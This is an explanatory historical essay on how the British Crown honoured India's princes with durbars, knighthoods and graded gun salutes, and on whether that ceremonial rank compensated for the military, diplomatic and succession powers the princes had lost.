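# British honours and durbars for the Indian princes, and whether ceremonial rank can make up for lost power

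## What the Indian princes lost to Britain and what they kept

From 1858 to 1947 the British Crown governed about three-fifths of India through its own officials and left the rest to several hundred hereditary Indian rulers, whom the British called princes. The Crown conducted these rulers' foreign relations, limited their armies and settled disputes over who should inherit their thrones. It also honoured them with elaborate ceremony. It fixed the number of cannon shots that greeted each of them on formal occasions, admitted many of them to orders of knighthood, and held three large assemblies at Delhi, known as durbars after the formal court of an Indian ruler. People at the time sometimes described the ceremony as a substitute for power, and the idea has lasted. Whether it is right depends first on how much power the princes had lost. They had lost a great deal, but less than the familiar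 picture of splendid, powerless rulers suggests.

### The states

A princely state was a territory that a hereditary Indian ruler governed under British supremacy, without direct British administration. According to the Indian States Committee (1929), a three-man inquiry under Sir Harcourt Butler that the British government appointed to examine its relations with the princes, the one feature common to all the states was that the law of British India did not apply there. The committee counted 562 states and estates, which covered 598,138 square miles and held 68.7 million people, about two-fifths of the area and one-fifth of the population of India without Burma. Other counts are higher, partly because officials disagreed about what to include. Lee-Warner, the leading British authority of his day, complained in *The Native States of India* (1910) that the official gazetteer had reached 693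 by including Nepal and the Shan states of Burma.

The states varied too much in size for averages to be useful. Hyderabad, the largest by population, had 12.5 million people, 82,700 square miles and a revenue of about £5 million a year. At the other extreme, Keen (2003), in *The Power Behind the Throne*, a study of British relations with the states, cites Veja-no-ness, in the western peninsula of Kathiawar, which had three-tenths of a square mile and 184 inhabitants. Only twenty-eight states had more than half a million people. On the committee's figures, the 108 states whose rulers sat by right in the Chamber of Princes, a consultative assembly set up by the Crown in 1921, accounted for about 86 per cent of the princely land and 87 per cent of its people, while the 327 smallest estates shared about 1 per cent of each. In most of those small estates, British-appointed officers already exercised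 part of the criminal, civil and revenue jurisdiction, so only roughly the top hundred princes had real power to lose.

### How the treaties took away armies and diplomacy

The East India Company, a London trading company with a royal charter of 1600, made most of the important treaties. As the Mughal empire broke up in the eighteenth century, its successor states fought one another for revenue and labour, and the Company could offer them disciplined troops. Under its standard arrangement, the subsidiary alliance, the Company agreed to protect a ruler and keep a force of its own soldiers in or near his territory, and the ruler paid for them in cash or by handing over land.

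Lee-Warner traces the arrangement in Hyderabad to 1766, when it began with a right to a small force. The force grew from two battalions to four, then six, and finally to 8,000 infantry and 1,000 cavalry. In 1800 the Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, paid for these troops by giving up the districts he had gained from the wars against Mysore. A later treaty defined the force's duties as protecting the Nizam, putting down rebels and general defence. A ruler with such a force at hand had less use for an army of his own, and sometimes the Company would not let him keep one. Its 1801 treaty with Oudh, in the north, required the ruler to dismiss all his troops except five battalions of foot, two thousand horsemen, three hundred gunners and some armed men for collecting taxes and attending officials.

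The payments also put rulers' territory at risk. Many rulers could not predict their revenue from month to month, and when they fell behind, the Company's unpaid troops mutinied and the Company took territory to stabilise the finances. Keen repeats the historian Christopher Bayly's observation that a system meant to limit British expansion ended up driving it. Sindhia, the Maratha ruler of Gwalior, had a right to such a force under his early treaties but never called for it because he preferred not to have a British-commanded army on his frontier.

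The princes lost control of their diplomacy in stages, as the treaties that Lee-Warner quotes show. In 1800 the Nizam promised not to negotiate with any other power without first consulting the Company. In 1818 Holkar, the ruler of Indore, agreed neither to send envoys to other states nor to receive them without British consent. The ruler of Satara, a state that the Company created a year later, had to send even his letters about marriages through a British agent if the other party lived outside his authority. By 1881 the Maharaja of Mysore could communicate with other states only through the Governor-General, the head of the British government in India. Lee-Warner thought this last clause fairly described every state's position by then, including the states that had never signed such a clause.

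The princes lost the right to make war along with the right to negotiate. *On this day, 200 years ago Udaipur Royalty signed treaty* (Udaipur Times, 2018), published for the bicentenary, reprints the ten short articles of the treaty with Udaipur, a Rajput state in the north-west. The Maharana, Udaipur's ruler, accepted British supremacy and promised "subordinate co-operation". He would attack nobody, submit his disputes to British arbitration, and supply troops on demand. He would also pay a quarter of his revenue as tribute for five years and three-eighths for ever after. In return he got British protection and, under the ninth article, would always be "absolute ruler of his own country". More than a century later the princes' lawyers were still arguing that "subordinate co-operation" meant only military co-operation, but the Indian States Committee rejected the argument. It also noted that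 only forty states had treaties; many of the others held a sanad, a written grant or recognition from the Crown, and some had neither.

### The Resident

The Resident was the British official whom the Company, and later the Crown, posted to a large state to advise and watch its ruler. Smaller states, or groups of them, had a Political Agent. The title "Resident" was deliberately modest. Keen, following the historian Michael Fisher, explains that a chartered company could not properly appoint ambassadors, and that a Resident cost less and raised fewer awkward questions of precedence.

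From 1792 onwards some fifty-five states agreed to pass their foreign correspondence through their Residents. Where a state had a subsidiary force, the Resident controlled it, and it was usually the strongest body of troops in the state, so his advice carried weight. Residents varied enormously in how far they used this influence. In Hyderabad after 1809 the Resident and the Governor-General discussed the merits of each candidate for chief minister, then ran much of the state's business through the man who got the post. Yet when the rulers of Oudh and Gwalior asked for British troops and revenue officials to help reform their administrations, the Company refused and offered advice instead.

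Princes could also keep information from Residents. According to The India Forum's *India's Princes, the Ingenious Rebels against the Crown* (2022), the Resident at Hyderabad complained in 1922 that he had not had five minutes' confidential conversation with the Nizam, and the rulers of Jaipur kept their tribute down by hiding millions of rupees of revenue for decades. A Resident had a small staff and worked in a court whose nobles had reasons not to talk to him, so he had less power than the treaties suggest.

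### Paramountcy

Paramountcy was Britain's claimed supremacy over the princely states, including the right to intervene in them, and nobody ever fixed its limits. The Indian States Committee failed to find a formula for it and concluded that "Paramountcy must remain paramount". In Hyderabad, the treaty of 1800 declared that the Company had no concern with the Nizam's subjects, over whom he was "absolute", but by 1804 the British were pressing their choice of chief minister on him, and by 1820 British officers were supervising his districts. The committee justified this by usage, meaning that what the British had done for long enough, and the states had put up with, became part of the relationship whatever the treaties contained. In 1926 the Viceroy, the Crown's representative in India, told a later Nizam more bluntly that British supremacy did not rest on treaties alone and that no Indian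 ruler could negotiate with Britain as an equal. The theory came from the jurist Sir Henry Maine, who argued in 1864 that sovereignty is a bundle of separate rights which different holders can share, but that independence cannot be divided, and that India had only one independent sovereign. This is the British side of a legal dispute, and the committee was hardly neutral about whether Britain had the right to intervene. Its account of what happened is harder to dispute, because the princes' own lists of grievances described interventions far beyond the treaties.

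After the revolt of 1857, the Crown took over from the East India Company and gave up the Company's practice of annexing states whose rulers misgoverned or died without an heir. The Crown promised to respect the princes' rights and dignities, and in 1862 it confirmed in writing that they could adopt heirs. It kept the right to intervene against flagrant misrule.

### What a large ruler held

The division of powers below is roughly that of a larger state in the early twentieth century, as the Indian States Committee and Lee-Warner describe it. Some states kept more power than this, and others less.

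| Matter | What the ruler held | What the British held |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign relations | Nothing of substance | All dealings with foreign countries; a veto on transfers of territory between states |
| War and armies | Troops of his own, within limits | War and peace; limits on numbers, recruitment, arms and forts; passage and quarters for British troops |
| Succession | A direct heir normally followed him; he could adopt one with consent | Recognition of every heir; disputed successions; government while an heir was a child |
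| Law, courts and police | His own, over his own subjects | Jurisdiction over Europeans, military stations and many railway lands |
| Revenue | Taxation and spending | Tribute or subsidy from some states; a strong hand in railways and telegraphs |
| Patronage | Offices, land grants and pensions | Pressure, at times, over the choice of chief minister |
| Religion | His standing as a Hindu, Muslim or Sikh ruler | Suppression of practices such as widow-burning and infanticide |
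| Rank | Distinctions at his own court | Precedence among princes; British honours; control over accepting foreign ones |

The powers in the middle column were substantial. In 1929 only thirty of the 108 leading states had legislative councils, and most of those councils could only advise. Fifty-six states had a fixed privy purse, a set allowance for the ruler's household, which suggests that in the other fifty-two the ruler still largely decided how much of the state's money was his own. Nearly sixty million people lived in these 108 states.

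The princes also still had armies, which The India Forum puts at 314,000 men in the late nineteenth century, though the British tried to keep modern weapons away from them until 1879. The rulers were no longer free to use these armies against a neighbour or against Britain. They also had religious standing that the British needed. When the Ottoman empire, whose sultan was also caliph of Islam, entered the First World War on the other side, the British asked the Nizam to urge Indian Muslims to stay loyal.

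Historians disagree about how much the domestic powers were worth. In her general history of the princes, reviewed in Sahota's *The Vanishing Prince* (2005), Barbara Ramusack holds that many of them remained autonomous rulers with substantial power at home. Keen thinks British rule greatly diminished the prince's role in the late nineteenth century. On her account, this happened more through officials and procedures than through open commands. The British installed them while a ruler was a child, and they were still running his state when he came of age. The difference in period helps reconcile the two views. Keen covers 1870 to 1909, which includes the years around 1900 when intervention was at its height, but from 1909 the declared policy was to leave the princes alone as far as possible. The Indian States Committee counted only eighteen cases of active interference in the ten years before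 its report, and in three of them the ruler lost his powers. That is a British count, and it presumably leaves out a great deal of informal pressure from Residents. Still, princes seem to have had more freedom at home in 1925 than in 1900.

Britain also guaranteed the princes their thrones, which the table does not show. The committee accepted a duty to protect a prince against rebellion, and even against a widespread popular demand to replace him with another form of government, although Britain would then press him to make reforms. As early as 1817, Sir Thomas Munro, later Governor of Madras, warned that a subsidiary force tended to make the government of any country that had one "weak and oppressive". Lee-Warner wrote of "a sense of irresponsibility" among rulers whom the British had made safe from revolt, in a passage from his first edition quoted in The Spectator's *The Protected Princes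 of India*. The guarantee was often bad for the subjects but worth a lot to the ruler, and it means that the princes were never compensated with ceremony alone. They also had a secure throne, an income and a country to govern.

### Status and control

Status is the respect and rank that other people grant a person, and control is the person's ability to decide what happens. People who have one usually have the other, so it is hard to tell which they want. British India only partly separated the two, because the princes kept much of their control at home and the Crown also controlled their status by settling precedence and granting honours.

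Whether the honours secured the princes' loyalty is a separate question from whether they made up for what the princes had lost. A ruler might stay loyal because Britain protected him, or because he could not win a fight, and resent the arrangement all his life. He might also prize every gun of his salute and still want his lost district back. The Indian States Committee called the princes' devotion to the Crown "a glory of the Empire", but it existed because a group of princes had asked in 1927 for an inquiry into their relations with Britain. Many of the seventy replies to its questionnaire included requests for higher salutes and titles, as well as for new boundaries, the return of territory that had changed hands long before, and the reversal of British decisions from almost any point in the previous century.

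An essay in The India Forum quotes an administrator who thought that losing real power had made the princes "more anxious to preserve forms that yet remain of royalty". The essay fairly objects that the British were just as keen on the forms. Even if the administrator was right, the princes' anxiety is evidence that the forms mattered to them, but it leaves open whether the forms were enough. Showing that honours bought loyalty would require cases in which a ruler's conduct changed with his honours while his protection and income stayed the same. Showing that rank made up for lost power would require examples of princes who stopped asking for control once they had rank, or who willingly gave up some control for it.

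## How the British took over and changed Mughal court ceremony

Most of the forms of royalty that the princes were anxious to preserve came from the court of the Mughals, the Muslim dynasty that ruled most of India in the seventeenth century. As Keen points out, even Hindu and Sikh leaders in open revolt against the Mughals kept using the imperial system of honours, and the East India Company later adopted it too. The main occasion for these honours was the durbar, where a subordinate offered his ruler nazr, a present of gold coins, and the ruler might give him a khilat, a set of robes. The British kept up both gifts into the twentieth century, although by then the exchange meant something rather different.

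### A morning at Shah Jahan's durbar

Sarkar's *Studies in Mughal India* (1919) reconstructs the working day of the emperor Shah Jahan (reigned 1628–1658) from Persian court histories. Soon after sunrise he showed himself at a window in the wall of Agra fort, and people on the river bank below bowed to him and sent up petitions on a string. At about twenty to eight he came through a door at the back of the Hall of Public Audience and sat down in a raised marble alcove, and the durbar began.

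Everyone else was already standing in place. The emperor's sons stood to his right and left and could sit only when he told them to. His personal attendants stood near the two pillars closest to the alcove. The chief officers of state faced him in rows by rank, and the other nobles and courtiers lined the three open sides of the hall. A silver railing ran round the hall. Men who ranked below a commander of two hundred stood outside it, behind a second railing of painted wood, with archers, musketeers and some of the nobles' retainers. Dawn's *Past present* (2010), a newspaper history column, reports that senior nobles stood about three and a half yards from the throne, and others between ten and twenty. Nobody could talk to his neighbour or leave his place without permission. An emperor who was angry with a noble might tell him to stay away for some days.

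The master of ceremonies first taught a newcomer how to behave. Guards searched him, officials announced him, and he made a deep salute whose form changed from reign to reign. Then he presented his gift. If the emperor wished to favour him, the emperor took the gift with his own hands and said a few words. Otherwise, the newcomer had to leave.

The gift could be nazr, the ruler's own coins, or peshkash, larger valuables such as elephants, horses or jewels. Keen, following the anthropologist Bernard Cohn, explains that by offering nazr a man acknowledged the ruler as the source of his wealth. In return the ruler gave a khilat, a graded set of clothes, sometimes with a horse or an elephant. According to Dawn, the recipient put the robe on straight away, reappeared in it before the court and saluted four times.

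All this took place during ordinary government business. The Paymaster-General reported the petitions of military officers, and Shah Jahan promoted some of the officers immediately. Newly appointed men bowed and took their leave, usually with a robe and a present of jewellery, a horse or arms. The emperor then dealt with the crown lands, the despatches of provincial governors and grants to poor scholars. Grooms led in his horses and elephants so that he could catch any officer who was stealing their feed. The session lasted about two hours. Men who received a robe had often just been given a post too, so they gained honour and power together.

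### What the robe was supposed to do

Scholars have argued that the khilat made its wearer part of the ruler. F. W. Buckler, whom Keen quotes, wrote in the 1920s that an eastern king embodied a whole system of rule and used the robe to take into his own body the people who shared in it. Codell, in *On the Delhi Coronation Durbars, 1877, 1903, 1911*, quotes Cohn's version, in which "clothes literally are authority" and pass from one person to another. The Mughals certainly thought the king's person was special. Abu'l-Fazl, one of the emperor Akbar's courtiers, wrote in *A'in-i Akbari*, his account of Akbar's government, of a divine light that God transfers directly to kings. But this belief about kings does not show that anyone thought a robe could pass the light on to its wearer.

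The theory fits some older customs well. The historian Stewart Gordon, writing in Education About Asia (2019), reports that the Sassanian kings of Persia gave their nobles robes every year that the kings themselves had worn. The theory is much harder to apply to the courts of Muslim India. Codell notes that recent studies have found that the robes came from something like a factory system, and that the monarch had often never worn them. Rulers kept thousands in store for the regular summer and winter presentations. AramcoWorld puts the output of a fourteenth-century sultan of Delhi at close to 200,000 robes a year, some of them from his own workshops. At more than five hundred a day, he cannot have worn many of them himself.

 

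On Gordon's account, the robes had force because the king gave them himself, in front of the whole court. A ruler expected to employ the man he robed, and the man expected to serve him, with his life if necessary. When the Moroccan traveller Ibn Battuta reached Delhi in the 1330s, attendants took him and his companions to a side hall and dressed them from turban to shoes. They came out to the acclaim of the nobles, and the sultan offered all of them jobs. Rulers also gave robes to poets for a witty couplet and to wrestlers for a good match, so some khilats were more like a generous tip.

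According to Keen, Cohn held that the British turned a ritual of incorporation into one of subordination. Yet Cohn also described the Mughal gifts as pledges of obedience, by which the recipient accepted that the giver was his superior, so the ritual already involved subordination under the Mughals. The clearer difference is that a Mughal officer often received a share in running the empire along with his robe, while a prince under the British did not.

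### The Company's store of presents

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Keen writes, the Company's men took nazr and peshkash for payments that bought favours, and then treated those favours as trading "rights". Their reading was understandable, because under Akbar anyone who submitted a petition had to bring the emperor a gift, although Dawn adds that its value did not matter, which would be odd for a fee. At the end of the eighteenth century, Parliament and the Company's directors tried to stop employees from making private fortunes in India by declaring that an employee who accepted nazr, peshkash or a khilat was taking a bribe.

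The Company still needed a visible way for allied rulers to express loyalty, so its officials now sat where the ruler had sat, accepted the peshkash and handed out the khilats, in meetings that Indians could recognise as durbars. They did this when a prince called at Government House in Calcutta and when the Governor-General or his subordinates went on tour. Most Residents tried to show other Europeans that they considered much of the ceremony "empty pageant", but they took it seriously enough in front of Indians.

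The British also ran the exchange of gifts like a government department. Officials never kept what they received. Clerks listed and valued each object and deposited it in the toshakhana, the government's store for presents. The government might then give it to another Indian or auction it in Calcutta to buy more gifts. Officials told Indians beforehand exactly how much they could offer, so that the gifts on each side were roughly equal in value. The Mughals had also graded their robes by value, but balancing the exchange was new. A king could show his wealth by giving lavishly to a favourite, whereas a balanced exchange showed that neither side owed the other anything.

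### The Begum of Bhopal, 1901

Keen's best example is the installation of Sultan Jahan as Begum, or female ruler, of the central Indian state of Bhopal. The surviving official report lists many prices. Attendants carried in a khilat from the Viceroy worth Rs 10,000. The Agent to the Governor-General, the senior British official for the region, took an emerald and pearl necklace from the khilat, tied it round the Begum's neck and seated her on the Chair of State. She gave the usual nazr of gold coins called mohurs and promised to follow the traditions of her house. Her husband then received his own khilat, also worth Rs 10,000. The Agent put a pearl and ruby necklace on him, fixed a jewel to his turban, wrapped a shawl round his shoulders and belted a sword round his waist. The husband gave 101 gold mohurs in return.

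According to the report, Bhopal had supplied the articles for both khilats, and the nazr went into Bhopal's own treasury. The Viceroy therefore neither spent nor gained anything when he gave Bhopal's ruler and her husband robes and jewels worth Rs 20,000 and they gave him coins in thanks.

Keen takes the report as a sign that the British defined palace ritual in money rather than symbols. The figures could equally support the opposite view, that only the gestures mattered, since nobody gained any money. The Agent brought the new ruler of Bhopal British recognition, which she needed and could not supply for herself. In 1873, a despatch from London had openly described the acceptance of such a payment as "a direct recognition" of a succession.

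Ceremony was also becoming separate from government inside the states. A prince's durbar had once been an open discussion between him, his kinsmen and other powerful people. Keen writes that by 1900 the ceremonial durbar only celebrated the great festivals, while a smaller state council, under growing British influence, governed.

### An emperor on a pension

While the Company was learning to behave like an Indian ruler, the Mughal emperor was still its nominal sovereign, and he remained so until 1857. British troops took Delhi in 1803, and from then on he lived there on a Company pension. Company officials paid him ceremonial visits, while British tourists wandered through his neglected audience halls and sometimes arranged to meet him.

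Indian rulers still took the Mughal emperor seriously. According to an essay published by the Indian Cultural Forum, the new rulers of Jodhpur and Jaipur wanted the emperor to invest them, but the British refused. When Malhar Rao Holkar succeeded at Indore, the British government in Calcutta had to insist that a khilat from the emperor was neither necessary nor allowed. The Nizam of Hyderabad showed great reverence, in front of the local British officers, when he received an imperial order granting him titles. These rulers had nothing to fear from the emperor, who lived on a pension and had no army. They seem to have wanted his recognition because other people still respected it, and the British probably would not have bothered to forbid it if it had been worthless.

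In May 1857 soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut, rode to Delhi and asked the emperor, Bahadur Shah, to lead them. He was over eighty and never really controlled the men who fought in his name. His title gave scattered mutineers a common figurehead and an older government they could claim to be restoring, though it did not cause the revolt, since the soldiers had mutinied before they reached him. After the British retook the city, they held Christian services in his audience hall and quartered Sikh cavalry in the imperial mosque. They tried Bahadur Shah and exiled him to Burma. His title still had some political force, but that force was useful to whoever had troops, and holding the title ruined him.

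### A king of the Company's making

Formally, Awadh (which the British spelled Oudh) was a Mughal province and its ruler, the Nawab, was the emperor's subordinate. According to Tornos India's *Nawab Ghazi-ud-Din Haider*, a tour company's page that draws on an older history, one of the emperor's sons lived in Lucknow, the Nawab's capital, and the Nawab's elephant had to kneel whenever the two men met in the street.

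In 1819 Lord Hastings, the Governor-General, decided that the Nawab of Awadh, Ghazi-ud-Din Haider, would be a useful "counterpoise" to the emperor if he became a king. The Nawab was surprised and nervous, but Hastings persuaded him. By then, according to Mughal Library's *Gifts from the Nawabs of Awadh*, the British had accepted a "perpetual loan" of two million rupees from him. He was crowned king in his palace at Lucknow, formally renounced his subordination to the emperor and struck coins in his own name.

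Becoming king gave him very little power. The treaty of 1801 had already forced Awadh to dismiss most of its army. By about the same time, according to Royal Ark, a website on royal genealogies, the Governor-General had something close to a veto over the succession. The site calls the new independence "largely symbolic". Kingship did not protect the dynasty either. In 1856, when its rulers had been kings for thirty-seven years, the Company declared that Awadh was misgoverned, deposed the last king, Wajid Ali Shah, and annexed the state.

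Wajid Ali Shah moved to Garden Reach, outside Calcutta, and built what Scroll.in describes as a new, smaller kingdom. He depended on British money, and the more officials criticised his extravagance, the more he spent. Scroll.in explains this as the behaviour of a humiliated man who meant to make trouble. That seems more likely than that a court without a country was enough for him, since he fought British officials for the rest of his life.

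Many Indians whom the Company did not control respected the emperor, so his title could become dangerous again. The kingship of Awadh was the Company's idea and served its purposes, and the Company felt free to abolish it. Two cases cannot establish a rule, especially when one dynasty had been imperial for centuries and the other royal for a generation. Still, most of the honours that the princes received after 1858 were like the Awadh title in that the British invented them and could change them.

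### Canning's durbars

With the emperor gone, the Crown had no rival as the source of honour in India. Keen writes that after Queen Victoria's proclamation of 1858, Lord Canning, the first Viceroy, made a series of long tours through north India to explain the new relationship. On these tours he held durbars for large numbers of princes, notables and officials.

At these durbars he rewarded Indians who had been loyal during the revolt with titles such as Raja, Nawab and Rai Sahib, and with special clothes and emblems like the old khilat. He also gave them pensions, land and exemptions from some administrative rules. The Crown soon added an order of knighthood, the Star of India, and later viceroys enlarged the durbar into the great gatherings at Delhi.

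Officials wrote ever more detailed rules for a prince's attendance. The rules covered what he wore, which weapons he carried, how many retainers he brought and how much nazr he could give. They also set where on the carpet the Viceroy would greet him and whether the Viceroy would stand to do so. The Viceroy could alter any of these to raise or lower a prince's standing. Mughal emperors had also used distance and gesture in this way, but princes under them had largely controlled ceremony within their own states. After 1858 the British increasingly regulated that as well.

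Canning's rewards are weak evidence that honours secured loyalty. The recipients chose their side in 1857, before he had given them anything. He may well have hoped to influence the next such choice, but he gave out the robes together with land and pensions, so landowners who stayed loyal afterwards may have done so to keep their land and income.

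## Gun salutes and the ranking of rulers

A ruler's gun salute was the easiest to compare of all the marks of rank that the Viceroy could alter, because it was a number. The custom came from the navy. Early cannon took so long to reload that a warship effectively disarmed itself by emptying its guns out to sea. Sailors fired odd numbers because an even number signified a death. The East India Company began to salute Indian rulers in the late eighteenth century, first from ships and later on land, and the Crown continued the practice after 1858.

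By the twentieth century the salute system had become bureaucratic. Under the Government of India's *Manual of Instructions to Officers of the Political Department*, troops fired salutes at military stations, and officers checked the department's Quarterly List for the number of guns that marked each prince's standing. Mughal officers had also held numerical ranks, such as commander of two hundred, but those numbers referred, at least in name, to the soldiers they commanded.

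### The scale

In 1947, 118 of the roughly 565 states had a salute. The table lists each state's hereditary salute and some of the other people who received the same number of guns.

| Guns | States in 1947 | Others with the same salute |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | – | The King-Emperor |
| 31 | – | The Viceroy; members of the royal family |
| 21 | 5 | Foreign sovereigns and heads of state |
| 19 | 6 | Ambassadors |
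| 17 | 13 | Governors of British provinces |
| 15 | 18 | Lieutenant-governors |
| 13 | 16 | Residents |
| 11 | 31 | Political Agents |
| 9 | 29 | The Portuguese governors of Daman and Diu |

The five states with the highest salute were Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda, Gwalior, and Jammu and Kashmir. Counts of the states at lower levels vary slightly, and one puts thirty at nine guns. About 450 states had no salute.

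According to The Royal Ark, rank depended loosely on prestige, which could come from territory, military strength or lineage. The results were sometimes odd. Sachin, a west-coast state of forty-nine square miles, had nine guns, while the Aga Khan, who led a branch of Shia Islam and ruled no territory, had eleven as a personal distinction.

The right-hand column shows where the British placed their own officials on the scale. Twenty-nine rulers had fewer guns than a Political Agent, and another thirty-one had the same number. A minor ruler could therefore have a lower salute than the official who supervised him. At the top of the scale, the salutes did not show who made the decisions in Hyderabad. The Nizam had twenty-one guns and the Resident at his court had thirteen, although earlier Residents had run much of the Nizam's government through his chief minister.

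British officials wanted gun salutes too. In 1912 Major Prideaux, the Political Agent in Eastern Rajputana, a region of Rajput states in the north-west, complained that the Maharaja of Alwar gave him no salute on official visits or when he entered or left the state. The Maharaja had also failed to meet him at the railway station. Since the Maharaja followed the correct protocol for Prideaux's superior, the Agent to the Governor-General, he evidently knew the rules and did not think a Political Agent worth the trouble. Keen found no record of whether Prideaux ever received his salutes.

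### The style of Highness

A ruler with a salute of eleven guns or more was called "His Highness", even if he received the eleven only inside his own state. About ninety rulers qualified. Those with nine guns did not get the title until 1948, after the British had left. The step from nine guns to eleven was therefore worth more than most others, because it could change how everyone addressed a ruler.

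The British also limited the royal status that princes could claim. When a few princes planned to visit London for Queen Victoria's jubilee in 1887, officials agreed that none of them should call himself "Royal Highness". In 1902 Lord Curzon, then Viceroy, wrote that he was waging "quiet, but unceasing warfare" against princes who called their children the Royal Family, printed a royal crown on their writing paper or dressed their servants in royal scarlet. Officials also objected to the words "throne" and "reign". Holkar of Indore sent presents to various people in England every year, and when he sent the Queen a letter and two boxes of sesame seeds, officials advised her not to reply. They feared a reply might give him the idea that he was her equal.

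A prince could rise on the salute scale above other princes and most British officials, but he could not become a king.

### Hereditary, personal and local salutes

A hereditary salute belonged to the state and passed from one ruler to the next, while a personal salute belonged to one ruler and ended when he died. A local salute was a higher number of guns that applied only inside the ruler's own territory. In 1947, for example, the Maharaja of Bikaner had nineteen guns at home and seventeen elsewhere in India, while the ruler of Dholpur had a hereditary salute of fifteen and a personal salute of seventeen.

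Personal guns usually rewarded a ruler's own influence or services. According to The Royal Ark, local guns went particularly to rulers of widely recognised ancient lineage. The Government of India could easily grant these because it did not mind how many shots a ruler's artillery fired for him on his own land. Keen cites a file in which the government said it did not wish to interfere, even when the number exceeded what British gunners would have fired.

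Jaipur shows why a personal salute increase suited the British so well. In March 1869 they raised the Maharaja's salute from seventeen guns to nineteen for his lifetime, which cost them a little gunpowder when he visited. When he died, the salute could go back to seventeen, giving his heir a reason to earn the extra two guns for himself. By contrast, halving Jaipur's annual tribute two years later cost the British Rs 400,000 a year.

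These figures come from a secret memorandum of September 1876, kept with the *Letter from Major Charles Kenneth Mackenzie Walter*. Walter was temporarily in charge of British relations with the Rajputana states, and the Viceroy, Lord Lytton, wanted to know which favours would please their rulers at the coming assembly in Delhi. Walter thought they would most like more guns in their salutes, followed by the Order of the Star of India and then a cut in tribute. He quoted with full agreement a remark that "nothing touches the heart of a Chief so nearly as guns".

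Walter knew these rulers, so his ranking deserves some weight. But he was advising a government that much preferred granting guns to giving up revenue, and nobody had offered a chief the choice between two guns and Rs 400,000 a year. His memorandum also shows that the government could run out of favours to offer. He found it difficult to suggest anything for the Maharaja of Jaipur, who already had the two guns, the highest grade of the Star of India and the lower tribute.

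The British could also take guns away. In 1867 they cut the salute of Tonk, another Rajputana state, from seventeen guns to eleven because of the Nawab's misconduct. His successor got seventeen again when the Prince of Wales visited Agra, although Walter noted that the government had not yet made a general decision. In August 1869 the British cut Banswara's salute from fifteen guns to eleven, and Walter recorded that the reduction was to last six years.

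| State | Change | Hereditary salute in 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Tonk | 17 to 11 in 1867 | 17 |
| Jaipur | 17 to 19 in 1869, for one ruler's life | 17 |
| Banswara | 15 to 11 in 1869, for six years | 15 |
| Hyderabad, Baroda and Mysore | 21 to 19 in British territory, decided in 1873; 21 again for 1877 | 21 |
| Travancore | Raised to 21 in 1898 | 19 |
| Gwalior | Hereditary 21 in 1917 | 21 |
| Jammu and Kashmir | Hereditary 21 in 1921 | 21 |

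The British raised and lowered rulers in rank for decades but hardly changed the permanent order of the states. As the last column of the table shows, every hereditary salute except those of Gwalior and Kashmir was the same in 1947 as before these changes or, in Travancore's case, lower than the number its ruler had reached. Jaipur also had nineteen guns by 1947, but only as a local salute.

### Who had twenty-one guns

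Accounts seem to disagree about which princes had twenty-one guns, mostly because there were different kinds of salute. In early 1873 the rulers of Hyderabad, Baroda and Mysore all received twenty-one guns in British territory, as many as the Viceroy and more than the Governors of Madras and Bombay. In May the British decided to reduce all three to nineteen. The timing suited the British, since the rulers of Hyderabad and Mysore were children and the Gaekwar, the ruler of Baroda, had only just come to the throne.

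Yet Codell, on The Victorian Web, writes that Lytton raised these three rulers to twenty-one guns for the assembly of 1877. If so, he was most likely restoring the salute they had held four years earlier. By the Delhi durbar of 1911, their states were still the only three with a hereditary salute of twenty-one guns.

Travancore, in the far south, is an apparent exception, as its Maharaja rose to twenty-one guns in 1898, according to Keen. This promotion was almost certainly personal. The official letter praised the Maharaja rather than the state, citing his twelve years as a wise and sympathetic ruler who had put the public interest before his own. In 1947 Travancore's hereditary salute was nineteen guns, with twenty-one only inside its borders.

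The reduction of 1873 soon seemed unwise in London. In 1874 Lord Salisbury, the minister responsible for India, discussed possible changes to the Gaekwar's court ceremonies. He expected the princes to keep losing power to the British, and he thought this was a good reason to leave their ceremonies alone. "They care most about the show; we care most about the power," he wrote. He hoped the two sides could get along peaceably on that basis, at least for some time.

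Few British statements describe a trade between rank and power so plainly. But Salisbury's claim was about keeping the peace. He did not say that ceremony made up for the princes' lost power, and his only evidence for what they cared about was his own impression.

By 1877 the British had also raised the Viceroy's salute from twenty-one guns to thirty-one to put him above the princes. In January of that year, The Spectator repeated a report in *The Times* that the great chiefs who had just received twenty-one guns as a special favour did not feel honoured at all. A chief who rose from nineteen guns to twenty-one had been two below the Viceroy and was now ten below. The princes claimed to be the Viceroy's equals outside their own territories and his superiors inside them, and according to the magazine they went home "very grumpily".

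This was one newspaper's report of another's, so the grumpiness may have been exaggerated in the retelling. But the arithmetic is right, and it exposes a weakness in the scheme. Guns had value only by comparison, so the British could cancel a prince's gain by giving more to someone else, and the princes could work this out for themselves.

### Gwalior and Kashmir

In 1876 Lytton proposed twenty-one guns for several princes, including Sindhia of Gwalior, the Maharaja of Kashmir and Holkar of Indore, and Walter asked him to add the Maharana of Udaipur. Whatever salutes these four received at Delhi, none had a hereditary twenty-one guns until Gwalior got it in 1917. Kashmir followed in 1921, and both grants rewarded the service of the state's soldiers in the First World War. Indore and Udaipur never received a hereditary twenty-one, and in 1947 they still had nineteen guns, or twenty-one within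 their own states.

A hereditary increase was a much bigger gift than a personal one, because the British could not offer it again to the ruler's heirs. Every later Sindhia would have twenty-one guns whether or not he sent anyone to fight, and since no prince had more than twenty-one, the British could not offer him more, only threaten to take some back. It apparently took a world war to make them give up this leverage, forty years after Lytton's proposal.

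Gwalior's promotion came during the war, so it may have encouraged Gwalior and other states to send more men. Kashmir's came three years after the fighting had ended and could only reward what its soldiers had already done. Neither promotion came before the service, so neither shows that a ruler fought because the British had honoured him. He might have fought in the hope of an honour, but he also had reason to fight because his throne depended on British protection.

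### Meeting the Viceroy

The marks of rank Keen lists include a ruler's dress, his retinue, his place on the carpet, his seat, when he entered the durbar tent, and whether the Viceroy would return his visit. Codell reports that for one meeting a government under-secretary specified that the Viceroy would receive the ruler inside the reception room, "one pace from the threshold".

These details had built up case by case, and officials later tried to tie them to the salutes. Keen cites a file on how many attendants the rulers of Benares, Rampur and Tehri could bring to a durbar. The aim was a uniform scale, classified by salute, for all meetings between the Viceroy and the princes. An official who knew a ruler's number of guns could look up the other details.

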